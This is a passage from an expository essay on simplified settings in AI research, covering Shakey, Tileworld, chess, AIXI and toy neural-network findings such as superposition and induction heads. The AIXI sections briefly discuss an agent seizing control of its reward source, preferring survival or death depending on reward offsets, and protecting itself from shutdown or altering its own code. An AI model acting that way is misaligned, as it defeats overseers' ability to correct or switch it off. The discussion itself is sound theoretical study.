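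Brooks explained the failure in a second paper that year, *Intelligence without Representation*. Suppose a hungry person is in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging just out of reach. Researchers would give a program this problem as a handful of statements, including that a person can stand on a chair, and the program would search for the right sequence of actions. But a real chair has a colour, a weight, perhaps a wobbly leg, and a shape that looks different from every side. Somebody had to find the chair in the scene and decide that what mattered about it was that a person could stand on it. In Brooks's view, that abstraction is the essence of intelligence, and the researchers had done it themselves before the program started.

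He also warned that when researchers test one module of a system in a simplified world, the module can come to rely on that world's simplified properties without anyone noticing. In a house with pale baseboards, for example, Shakey's camera might miss the line between wall and floor, and the robot could no longer correct its position. The planner would still produce valid routes, but they would start from the wrong place.

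Brooks therefore wanted researchers to build complete agents, even very simple ones, that work in changing environments with real sensors. He thought that AI had often mistaken old technical limits for principles. Alan Turing had considered giving a machine a body but decided that it was too large an undertaking. In 1948 he concluded that games and code-breaking were the best areas for studying machine thought because they required little contact with the outside world. Brooks notes that newcomers to a research tradition forget assumptions that its founders usually knew they were making.

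Shakey's admirers describe its legacy differently. Edward Feigenbaum, another contributor to the article by Kuipers and colleagues, phoned several well-known roboticists, who all called their robots grandchildren of Shakey. By 2014, three of these robots had together driven themselves 1,000 km around the buildings of Carnegie Mellon University, while Shakey probably never covered one kilometre. Both accounts can be true. Route-finding and other individual methods transferred because the conditions they needed could hold in other buildings, but that doesn't mean the whole system would have worked in an ordinary office.

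### Realism without robots

Brooks's remedy requires robots, which are expensive, slow to test and often broken. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, agreed that complete agents in real environments were worth studying but denied that the environments had to be physical. He proposed operating systems and databases, which are real in the relevant sense because people built them for their own purposes and not to test AI programs.

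Etzioni called agents of this kind softbots, short for software robots. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the Internet Softbot, which acted through commands for moving files, sending mail and logging in to other computers, and used the search services of the time as its sensors. An agent like this can't know in advance what is on every machine. Etzioni reports that work on a softbot for the UNIX operating system led his group to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to mix planning with action. Researchers would not have seen either problem while working with a complete list of blocks.

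He also argued that robots can distract researchers. A team may spend most of its time on wheels and cameras instead of the questions about reasoning that it wanted to answer. Brooks would reply that perception and movement are the question. He is right for someone who studies how animals get around, and a softbot would be a poor choice for that work. But a file system is enough for studying planning with incomplete information, because the agent doesn't know what the files contain until it looks.

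### The dispute about Tileworld

An artificial environment that changes by itself, and whose difficulty the researcher can adjust, is a third option between a blocks world and an operating system. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in an unpredictable grid world, where it pushes tiles into holes for points while holes appear and disappear. The researcher can change both how the robot reasons and the properties of its world to see which strategies suit which conditions.

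Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen discussed such testbeds in a 1993 AI Magazine article, in which they disagreed openly and wrote some sections separately. Hanks warned of the dangers of experimenting in the small. The Tileworld agents, he noted, had at most four basic actions and got complete, perfect information without any effort. They didn't have to consider the indirect effects of their actions, and their goals were all of one kind and hardly interacted. In his view, the experiments could matter only if they informed the design of a more interesting agent. Someone would therefore have to argue that the features Tileworld simulates can be studied in isolation, and that the lessons still apply once the simplifications are removed.

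A typical Tileworld question is how often an agent should reconsider its plan. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider, with cautious ones, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones when it changed fast.

A rough calculation shows both why this happens and what worried Hanks. Suppose every hole is ten moves away and has a fixed chance of disappearing in each unit of time. A bold agent always makes all ten moves, one per unit. A cautious agent checks the hole as it goes and sets off for another as soon as it finds the first has gone. Its checks add either one unit or ten to a full trip.

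| Chance that a hole disappears, per unit of time | Bold agent | Cautious agent, cheap checks | Cautious agent, expensive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.014 |

The numbers are holes filled per unit of time. When checks are quick, the cautious agent wins in the fast world, as in the experiment, but when they are slow, it loses in both worlds. A robot that has to stop and process a camera image before every move may well fall in the last column, so treating information as instant could be the simplification that produces the result.

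Pollack was more hopeful about the method, and in her part of the article she defended controlled experiments in simplified worlds. The arithmetic also gives her some support. Tileworld's adjustable settings let a researcher make information harder to get and find out how hard it must be before the advice changes, which Shakey's rooms did not allow.

Cohen's main concern was how to get from a testbed to a general claim. He returned to the dispute in a textbook chapter, *Ecological Validity* (Cohen, 1995), which takes its title from psychology. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist, had complained about experiments that flash an image for a tiny fraction of a second, unconnected to anything before or after it, because people never see anything like that in ordinary life. Cohen thinks Neisser and Hanks are making the same complaint, that researchers should not have to give up relevance to get control.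 In his view, complexity doesn't prevent control, since random sampling can turn most of the other factors into noise. But a well-controlled experiment can still be vacuous, and he suggests that the best protection is to have a real question behind it.

That advice is sensible but rather weak, because the people who built microworlds had excellent questions. Hanks is more specific and asks researchers to argue, for each simplification, that the conclusion would still hold without it.

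### Chess as a racing sport

A chess program plays the full game, under the same rules as people do, but it can still bypass what researchers hoped to learn from chess. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked to call chess the *Drosophila* of AI, a phrase he credited to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Geneticists breed *Drosophila*, a fruit fly, because it is cheap and reproduces quickly. They study it to learn about heredity, and few care about the flies for their own sake.

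In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. McCarthy complained that year, in a review called *AI as Sport*, that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for races. Tournaments reward strength, and the easiest way to strengthen a program was to have it examine more positions. Deep Blue examined around 200 million per second. A human player considers very few, and McCarthy wanted to understand how people pick the ones worth considering.

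A faster computer thus removed the need for good judgement about what to examine, although the game hadn't changed. Paischer and colleagues found the same kind of problem in gridworlds that were supposed to test memory but that agents without memory could solve. The remedy is also similar. A researcher who wants to study selective thinking could compare programs that are each limited to, say, a hundred positions per move. The best of them would probably play worse than Deep Blue, so a competition would not reward it.

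### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power

Theorists sometimes remove the limits on computation altogether. The best-known result is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At step k, AIXI chooses the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

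The symbols have the following meanings:

- a, o and r are the agent's action, its observation and its reward at each step. The present step is k and the last one that counts is m.
- q is a computer program that might describe the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what program q outputs when it receives the agent's actions as input.
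- "arg max" picks the action with the highest value, and Σ is a sum over all the possibilities written below it.

The last sum runs over every program that would have produced exactly what the agent has seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The rest of the formula adds up the rewards for each possible future, weighted by the programs that predict it, and assumes that the agent will also choose the best action at every later step.

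No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. Running it requires determining which programs eventually produce a given output, and no general procedure can do this, because some programs run forever.

### The case for solving the unlimited version first

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, argued in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that it is useful to start by assuming unlimited computing power. His example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game by itself. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a method that would play perfectly with unlimited time, by following every possible continuation to the end and assuming that each side picks its best move. It took another 47 years to build a machine that beat the world champion, but after 1950 programmers knew what they were trying to approximate.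 Brooks, a critic of such programs, wrote in 1991 that their basic approach had not changed since 1950.

Soares then asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories. The task is to write a program that makes it fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. According to Soares, nobody in 2015 knew how to write that program. More computing power wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew how to state the goal so that the machine would pursue actual diamond. AIXI doesn't solve this either. It maximises a number it receives from outside, and the easiest way to get a high number may be to take control of whatever sends it.

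Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the same case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fable set in a world where people have aircraft but no theory of gravity or calculus. A researcher called Beth is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming there is no air. Her critic objects that real rockets are not cannonballs and that the real Earth has an atmosphere. Beth agrees, but replies that if she can't say where to aim in the easy case, she is confused about how things move, and adding weather to the problem won't resolve that confusion.

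Both texts rely on the principle that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand it. This is persuasive, but solving the unlimited case doesn't show that someone understands the limited one. Shannon's method would play perfect chess with unlimited time, but it doesn't explain how a person finds a good move after considering a few dozen positions. Beth can ignore the air because gravity works without it, but a parachute designer couldn't, because parachutes need air to work.

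### What unlimited computing power deletes

In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two characters to show what theorists leave out when they assume an agent like AIXI. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He sees the game on a screen, acts through a few buttons, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material as everything else in it.

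The formula puts AIXI in Alexei's position. The programs q receive AIXI's actions as inputs and return observations, but none of them contains the calculation that selects those actions.

AIXI can learn that its rewards stop after certain events, but it can't represent a blow that leaves it running with worse reasoning. Even its treatment of death is odd. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed that a program that stops producing output can represent the agent's death, and that death then has the same value as a reward of zero from then on. AIXI therefore tries to survive if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it prefers to die if someone subtracts 1 from every reward, even though the subtraction doesn't change which of two equally long lives is better.

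**Modification.** The formula assumes that the same maximisation will select every later action. Emmy can't assume this, because she might rewrite herself, or someone else might rewrite her. Whether her future self will still want what she wants is an empirical question that she can get wrong.

AIXI is not computable, but every environment it considers is, so none of them contains AIXI. A finite agent can have the same problem. An agent that runs every program of up to 20 bits for a thousand steps each needs about two billion steps, so none of those programs could reproduce the agent's reasoning in a thousand steps. Under Javed and Sutton's Big World Hypothesis, the world is instead far larger than the agent.

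AIXI compares two actions by feeding each to the same program. Emmy's action is part of the world, which can mislead an agent that reasons by proof. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10, and can prove from her own source code that she will take the $5. In ordinary logic, any statement of the form "if I take the $10, then …" is then true because its first half is false, including "if I take the $10, I get nothing". She could take the $5 because of that statement, which would make the proof correct.

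All of this may be a distraction to a theorist who wants to know how evidence should change an agent's expectations. AIXI is a good model for that purpose, but a bad one for studying whether an AI system would protect itself from being switched off or tamper with its own code. For example, Kovarik and colleagues' method would rule AIXI out for the chalk-circle argument if breaking the restriction meant changing the agent's own program.

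### The part that unlimited computing power does not supply

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter himself, shows that even in AIXI's own idealised setting, whether it is an ideal agent depends on which universal Turing machine is used, a choice the formula leaves open. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so the choice determines how much weight AIXI gives each environment before it has seen anything.

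Suppose that doing nothing earns an agent a tenth of the highest possible return. Someone picks a machine on which a one-bit program describes a hell that looks exactly like the real world as long as the agent does nothing, but where the reward is zero forever after any other action. On the same machine, every other program starts with the same extra five bits. The hell then has a weight of 1/2 and all other programs together have at most 1/32, so the agent gives them a total probability of at most 1/17, or about 6%. Even if acting earned the highest possible return under every one of those programs, its expected return would be at most 6% of the maximum. That is less than the 10% from doing nothing, so the agent does nothing.

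The agent will also never find out that it is wrong. As long as it does nothing, the hell and the real world produce the same observations, so it can't tell them apart with any amount of computing power. This problem is worse for an agent that acts, because its actions determine which evidence it gets. An agent that only predicts receives the evidence whatever it believes, so a bad choice of machine matters less over time.

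Leike and Hutter proved a general version of this. For any computable policy, there is a machine that makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as the policy's expected return stays above some small threshold. They concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to the choice of machine. Deciding when to risk exploring is one of the oldest problems in reinforcement learning, and AIXI moves it into the choice of the machine U, which a person makes in advance, rather than solving it. This is close to Brooks's complaint about the chair, even though AIXI has unlimited computing power.

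### Whether finding the gap was a result

Defenders of both programmes can reply that showing what was missing is itself a result. Haugeland criticised SHRDLU, but he credited Winograd and his colleagues with the important discovery that "the world cannot be decomposed into independent fragments" (quoted in The Universe of Discourse). Before anyone had tried, it was reasonable to think that it could.

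The same reply is stronger for AIXI. Because Hutter wrote down an exact formula, a reader can point to the place where the agent's actions enter the environment from outside. Leike and Hutter could prove their theorem only because "optimal" had a precise meaning. In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein repaired part of the definition by publishing a formal way for powerful agents to reason about worlds that contain other agents like themselves, which AIXI can't do. Their agents still have more computing power than any real machine and still can't be damaged.

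However, eventually noticing a gap isn't enough to make it a discovery. Researchers spent about ten years on microworlds before they faced the problem of common sense, and Dreyfus had been predicting trouble since the 1960s. The reply works best when a simplification's failure shows what to add next, as in the engineer's resonance. AIXI did rather well by that standard. SHRDLU's failure showed that the blocks world was too small but gave few clues about what a larger one should contain.

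### Nuisance or problem

Most of these disputes are about whether the simplification removed a nuisance or the phenomenon to be explained. The same simplification can do either, depending on what the researcher is studying.

| Simplification | Removes a nuisance when the question is | Removes the problem when the question is |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of blocks (SHRDLU) | How grammar and a known scene together fix what a sentence refers to | How people understand an offer to trade |
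| Painted blocks and dark baseboards (Shakey) | How to find the shortest route | How to recognise objects in an ordinary room |
| Free, perfect information (Tileworld) | How an agent should respond once it knows that a goal has gone | How often it should look |
| Unlimited positions per move (chess) | What perfect play is | How a player decides what to consider |
| An agent outside its world (AIXI) | How evidence should change expectations | Whether an agent protects or alters itself |

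To apply the test, a researcher can ask who does the omitted work. People painted Shakey's rooms to make them easier for the robot to see, which did part of the vision work for it. If the target system will have to do that work itself, and the work is part of the phenomenon being studied, the simplified setting has removed the problem. "Intelligence" was far too broad a phenomenon for this test, and its breadth let researchers count success with blocks as progress on everything else.

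If the omitted feature comes in degrees, researchers can also test their answer by restoring a little of it and seeing whether the result changes. For example, they can penalize a Tileworld agent each time it looks, or repaint one of Shakey's blocks. Some omissions can't be partly reversed, such as AIXI's placement of the agent's reasoning outside its environment, because the reasoning is either part of the environment or outside it.

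## What very small neural networks have shown about large ones

Many researchers study toy networks, which are very small neural networks trained on artificial data, because they can work out completely what these networks do. They can't do this for a large language model. The LessWrong essay *the pea the mouse and the llm* defends toy problems by comparing them with laboratory mice, much as Patterson and colleagues compared simple environments with experiments on rats. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* goes further, suggesting that models with a few neurons may be all that neuroscience needs.

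AI researchers are well placed to check such results because they can look for the same mechanism inside a large model. They have done this for four well-known findings from toy networks, and the outcomes differed considerably.

### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Many researchers think networks represent features as directions in the space of their activations, the numbers their units produce. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. But single units in real networks often respond to several unrelated properties, which suggests that networks store more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition.

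Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to watch this happen. They left out language, attention and almost everything else. The input x is simply a list of features. Each one is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

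Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants (the bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Two features can share a single dimension if one has weight 1 and the other −1. When only the first is active, with a value of 0.8, the network computes 0.8 for the first and −0.8 for the second. ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active, because they partly cancel. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, that happens in one input out of 400. A network that reserved the dimension for one feature would miss the other whenever it was active, which is one input out of 20. With the bias at zero, the average squared error is p²/3 for sharing and p/3 for reserving, where p is the probability that a feature is active. The error from sharing is therefore 20 times smaller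 when p is 0.05 and the same when p is 1. Without the ReLU, sharing is never better than reserving.

Elhage and colleagues also trained the network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

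In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. Suppose every direction has length 1 and only one feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the ReLU, that feature's output is 1, its two neighbours' outputs are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. ReLU removes the negative numbers but not the 0.31s. A bias of −0.45 removes those too, and lengthening the directions to 1.2 keeps the correct output at about 1. However, these changes shrink smaller values, so a feature with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.27.

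The pentagon is also fragile. It formed with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, but when one became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

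### An artefact inside a toy network

Elhage and colleagues found that a small network could also compute with features in superposition, but a later dispute about this finding shows how a toy network can mislead. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had units.

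Bhagat and colleagues then found that a fixed random part of the set-up had mixed the features together. The network could lower its error by reproducing the mixture, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim still found support for the idea when they trained a network without the mixing. They penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which discourages the network from ignoring any feature completely. Their network handled all 100 features with 50 units, spreading each feature over 5 to 7 of them.

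An artefact like this would be much harder to find in a language model, where nobody knows what the correct computation is.

### Searching for features in language models

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers try to recover them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a long list of candidate features, called latents, using only a few at a time. If the language model stores sparse features in superposition, the latents should correspond to those features.

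The early results were encouraging. According to Shi and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 33.5 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents seemed to represent deception or security flaws in code, and activating selected latents changed the model's output to match.

Later work has made the latents look less like the model's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared just 30% of their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) shows that latents from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so the larger one's latents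 aren't basic units.

The most damaging comparison comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They held either the feature directions or the pattern of activity to random values and then ran the usual tests:

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
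| Changing the model's output by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

None of this refutes superposition. A language model could store features exactly as the toy network does while sparse autoencoders fail to find them. But it does make good scores for a sparse autoencoder weak evidence that the toy model is right. The latents can still be useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. Shi and colleagues report that, in a test on 500 concepts named in advance, methods trained on labelled examples detected the concepts better than the latents did.

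### Why the geometry differs

Language models also arrange their features differently from the toy network. Related features cluster together, and the months of the year lie in order around a circle. The standard account of superposition treats overlap between features as noise, so it predicts that features are as far apart as possible.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, traced the difference to one simplification. Most of the original experiments used independent features, but features in real text are correlated. The researchers kept the same kind of small network and changed the data. Each feature was now one of the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, not counting words such as "the", and was active if the word appeared in a passage.

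Overlap then became useful. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network rebuild the other. The directions formed clusters, and those for the months formed a circle. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights each solution needs. The squared weights must add up to about the number of features, here 10,000, if the network keeps every feature separate and filters out the noise, but only to about the number of dimensions if it uses the correlations.

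Elhage and colleagues had tested some correlated features in 2022, and their network placed those features side by side when it couldn't keep them at right angles. But the correlations they used were much simpler than those in text. The new result is a good example of how to repair a toy model, because the researchers restored one omitted property, kept the rest simple, and obtained the pattern seen in large models.

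### Superposition and the benefits of size

As language models grow, their prediction error falls along a regular curve. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy network to propose a reason. If a network stores only the most common features, its error depends on how common the others are, but if it stores all of them in superposition, most of the error comes from overlap between them. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the error should fall in proportion to 1/m. The toy network's error did fall this way, unless a few features were far more common than the others.

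Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the part of the error that depends on size to a power of 1/m, where m is the model's width. The best-fitting exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the toy model's prediction of 1. On the fitted curve, doubling the width cuts this part of the error by about 47%, rather than the predicted 50%.

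The match is striking for such a simple model, but it tests only part of the theory. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured overlap only in the output head, the last layer, which turns activations into predictions. Shi and colleagues point out that the fit therefore doesn't show what causes the error in the rest of the network. Wider models also usually have more layers, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues argue that the error from the layers should fall at a similar rate, but they can't test this in their toy network because it has no such layers.

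Theorists are still working out how the toy model behaves. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that some features get no direction when the network is too narrow, but every feature gets one once the width passes a critical value. This critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once.

### Induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers found one mechanism for it in two-layer Transformers that contained only attention. They had left out the MLP layers, which make up much of an ordinary Transformer and process each position in the text separately.

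The mechanism copies. Suppose a text mentions "Harbour Lane" and later contains the word "Harbour" again. The network predicts "Lane" in two steps:

1. An attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) in the first layer looks one word back from every position. At "Lane", it records that the preceding word was "Harbour".
2. When the network reaches the second "Harbour", a head in the second layer searches for a position with that record. It finds "Lane" and raises the probability that "Lane" comes next.

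The head that does the second step is an induction head. It uses the first head's output, so the mechanism needs two layers. The phrase doesn't need to have appeared in training, so the head can continue even a random sequence the second time it appears.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argued more broadly that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, including in large models. In small attention-only models, they showed that removing the heads weakened in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier.

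Something else that develops at the same time could still be responsible. The definition is also weak. Olsson and colleagues admitted that they had first used "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together, so finding a head that copies random sequences doesn't establish that it also helps a model translate from a few examples. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) adds that the underlying framework covers attention heads but not MLP layers.

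Researchers have since found causal evidence in ordinary language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers switched off all the induction heads while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads at random had little or no effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way of doing part of the task.

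The copying mechanism has therefore transferred well, better than most results from toy networks. The broader claim remains open because the test used artificial sequences suited to copying.

Theorists have meanwhile returned to two-layer models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified task and a modified Transformer, training changes the weights along only 19 dimensions. In experiments, three of these accounted for the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Researchers could test this prediction in larger models.

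### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small Transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as addition in which the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and held back part of each table for testing. The networks soon learned the entries they were trained on but did badly on the others, as one would expect from memorisation. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy on the held-back entries rose to nearly 100%. In one run, the network mastered its training entries in under a thousand steps and needed almost a million for the rest. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

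Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gave the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are only 12,769 such problems, so the researchers could check every one. The network had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding angles:

1. It converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency.
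2. It combines the two inputs with the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

A single frequency could in principle identify the correct answer, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.9985. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 10 gives the correct answer 2 and the best wrong answer 1.85, a margin about a hundred times larger. Nanda and colleagues' network used a handful of frequencies.

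They also found that the improvement was less sudden than it looked. The circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which need larger weights than a general rule does, and accuracy on the held-back problems rose.

Language models learn under different conditions from Power and colleagues' networks, which trained on a small table thousands of times. A language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so it can't begin by memorising all of it. Text also lacks a single exact rule like the one that defines modular addition.

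*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) nevertheless reports a form of grokking in a model with about 7 billion parameters that went through its training data once. The model memorised different groups of data at different times, and its performance on related tests improved only later. This is evidence for a delay between memorising and generalising, but it is a weaker finding than the original one, because performance on a broad test can improve for many reasons, including what the model learned from other data in the meantime. Nobody has recovered a circuit from that model that explains the delay as neatly as the one Nanda and colleagues found.

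*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking may become more relevant as developers run out of good text, because longer training could lead to generalization without new data. If developers repeat the same text many times, they will also recreate one condition of the original grokking experiments. They would still need to know whether a model of a given size generalizes in a reasonable time. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats this as a competition between the time a network takes to memorize and the time it takes to generalize.

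The circular representation may have carried over to large models better than the delay did. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent days of the week and months as circles. Altering those circles changed the model's answers to questions of a fixed form, which suggests that the model uses them. The circles could still arise from simpler features that the model has squeezed together, as the months did in Prieto and colleagues' work.

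### In-context learning as gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed a different explanation of in-context learning. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, in which each step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The researchers showed that a Transformer can carry out such steps on a small internal model while it processes a prompt.

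They reduced learning to linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of numbers, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, which follow a rule y = wx with an unknown w. The network then gets a new input, x*, and has to predict its y. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), then w is 2, and the correct answer for x* = 3 is 6.

Gradient descent starts with w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on half the squared error gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. A second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and further steps bring the prediction closer to 6.

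An attention layer can make the same prediction without calculating w. It compares the new input with each example by multiplying them, and uses the results to weight the examples' y values:

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3.

This is the same sum in a different order, so one attention layer computes the same result as one step of gradient descent, and several layers can compute several steps. The construction uses a simplified form of attention in which the weights don't have to add up to 1.

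Because a construction shows only what a network could do, von Oswald and colleagues also trained attention-only networks on simple regression problems. Either the trained weights matched the construction, or the networks made predictions very similar to those of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by adding a correction. The researchers claimed a full mechanistic understanding only for regression, but the idea that language models might learn from prompts in the same way attracted a lot of interest.

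Lingfeng Shen and colleagues tested that idea in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model pretrained on natural text. The two behaved differently, in ways that depended on the dataset and the number of examples. They also responded differently to the order of the examples. In the construction above, order can't matter, because 6 + 24 equals 24 + 6. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis for real language models.

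Other researchers had reported similarities between in-context learning and gradient descent in real models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn in context at all, got comparable similarity scores. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that random baselines got scores comparable to those of sparse autoencoders. Researchers looking for a toy network's mechanism in a large model should first check how often their test gives a positive result on networks that can't contain it.

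The training data probably explains the gap. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that the supporting evidence comes from Transformers trained on random instances of linear regression. Each prompt was a new problem of the same kind, so the network could do well only by learning a method for solving such problems. Shen and colleagues likewise object that these networks are trained explicitly for an ability that language models acquire as a by-product of predicting text. A language model that sees three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" may recognise a familiar task without doing anything that resembles fitting a line to the examples.

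Researchers could test this explanation by mixing increasing amounts of ordinary text into the regression prompts and recording when the network's behavior stops matching gradient descent. The construction correctly describes what attention can compute and is a good description of networks trained on regression, but it has not yet been shown to describe language models.

### Artificial tasks for comparing architectures

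These four findings concern mechanisms, but small networks may also help researchers choose between designs for large ones. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu argues in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) that small networks are better for this than moderately realistic experiments. University researchers can typically afford to pretrain a model with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and noise at that scale often hides the differences between architectures. He instead trains models on artificial tasks that each isolate one ability.

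One such ability is multi-hop retrieval, where the model has to find one fact in its input to look up another. If a text says that Ana works for Ben and Ben works in Leeds, answering which city Ana's boss works in takes two hops. Experiments of this kind led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, small additions to a network that mix each token's representation with those of its neighbours.

A 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tests whether differences on artificial tasks predict differences in real training, using real pretraining as the ground truth. Canon layers helped in every matched comparison at 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The artificial tasks had already shown this benefit in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. This benefit and nearly all the other differences were undetectable in real runs at university scale. The less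 realistic experiment was therefore the better predictor for this design choice. Theory backs the rules for rescaling learning rates with width, but no theory guarantees that artificial tasks will also be the better predictor for the next design choice.

The 2025 paper cited real runs at university scale as confirmation of its results, but the 2026 paper found that such runs hide most differences between architectures, so this confirmation was weaker than it seemed. The same research programme designed the tasks, used them to find Canon layers and ran the large test, which leaves room for the designer's bias that Castro warned about. An independent team could reduce that bias by using the tasks to predict the ranking of architectures that weren't developed on them.

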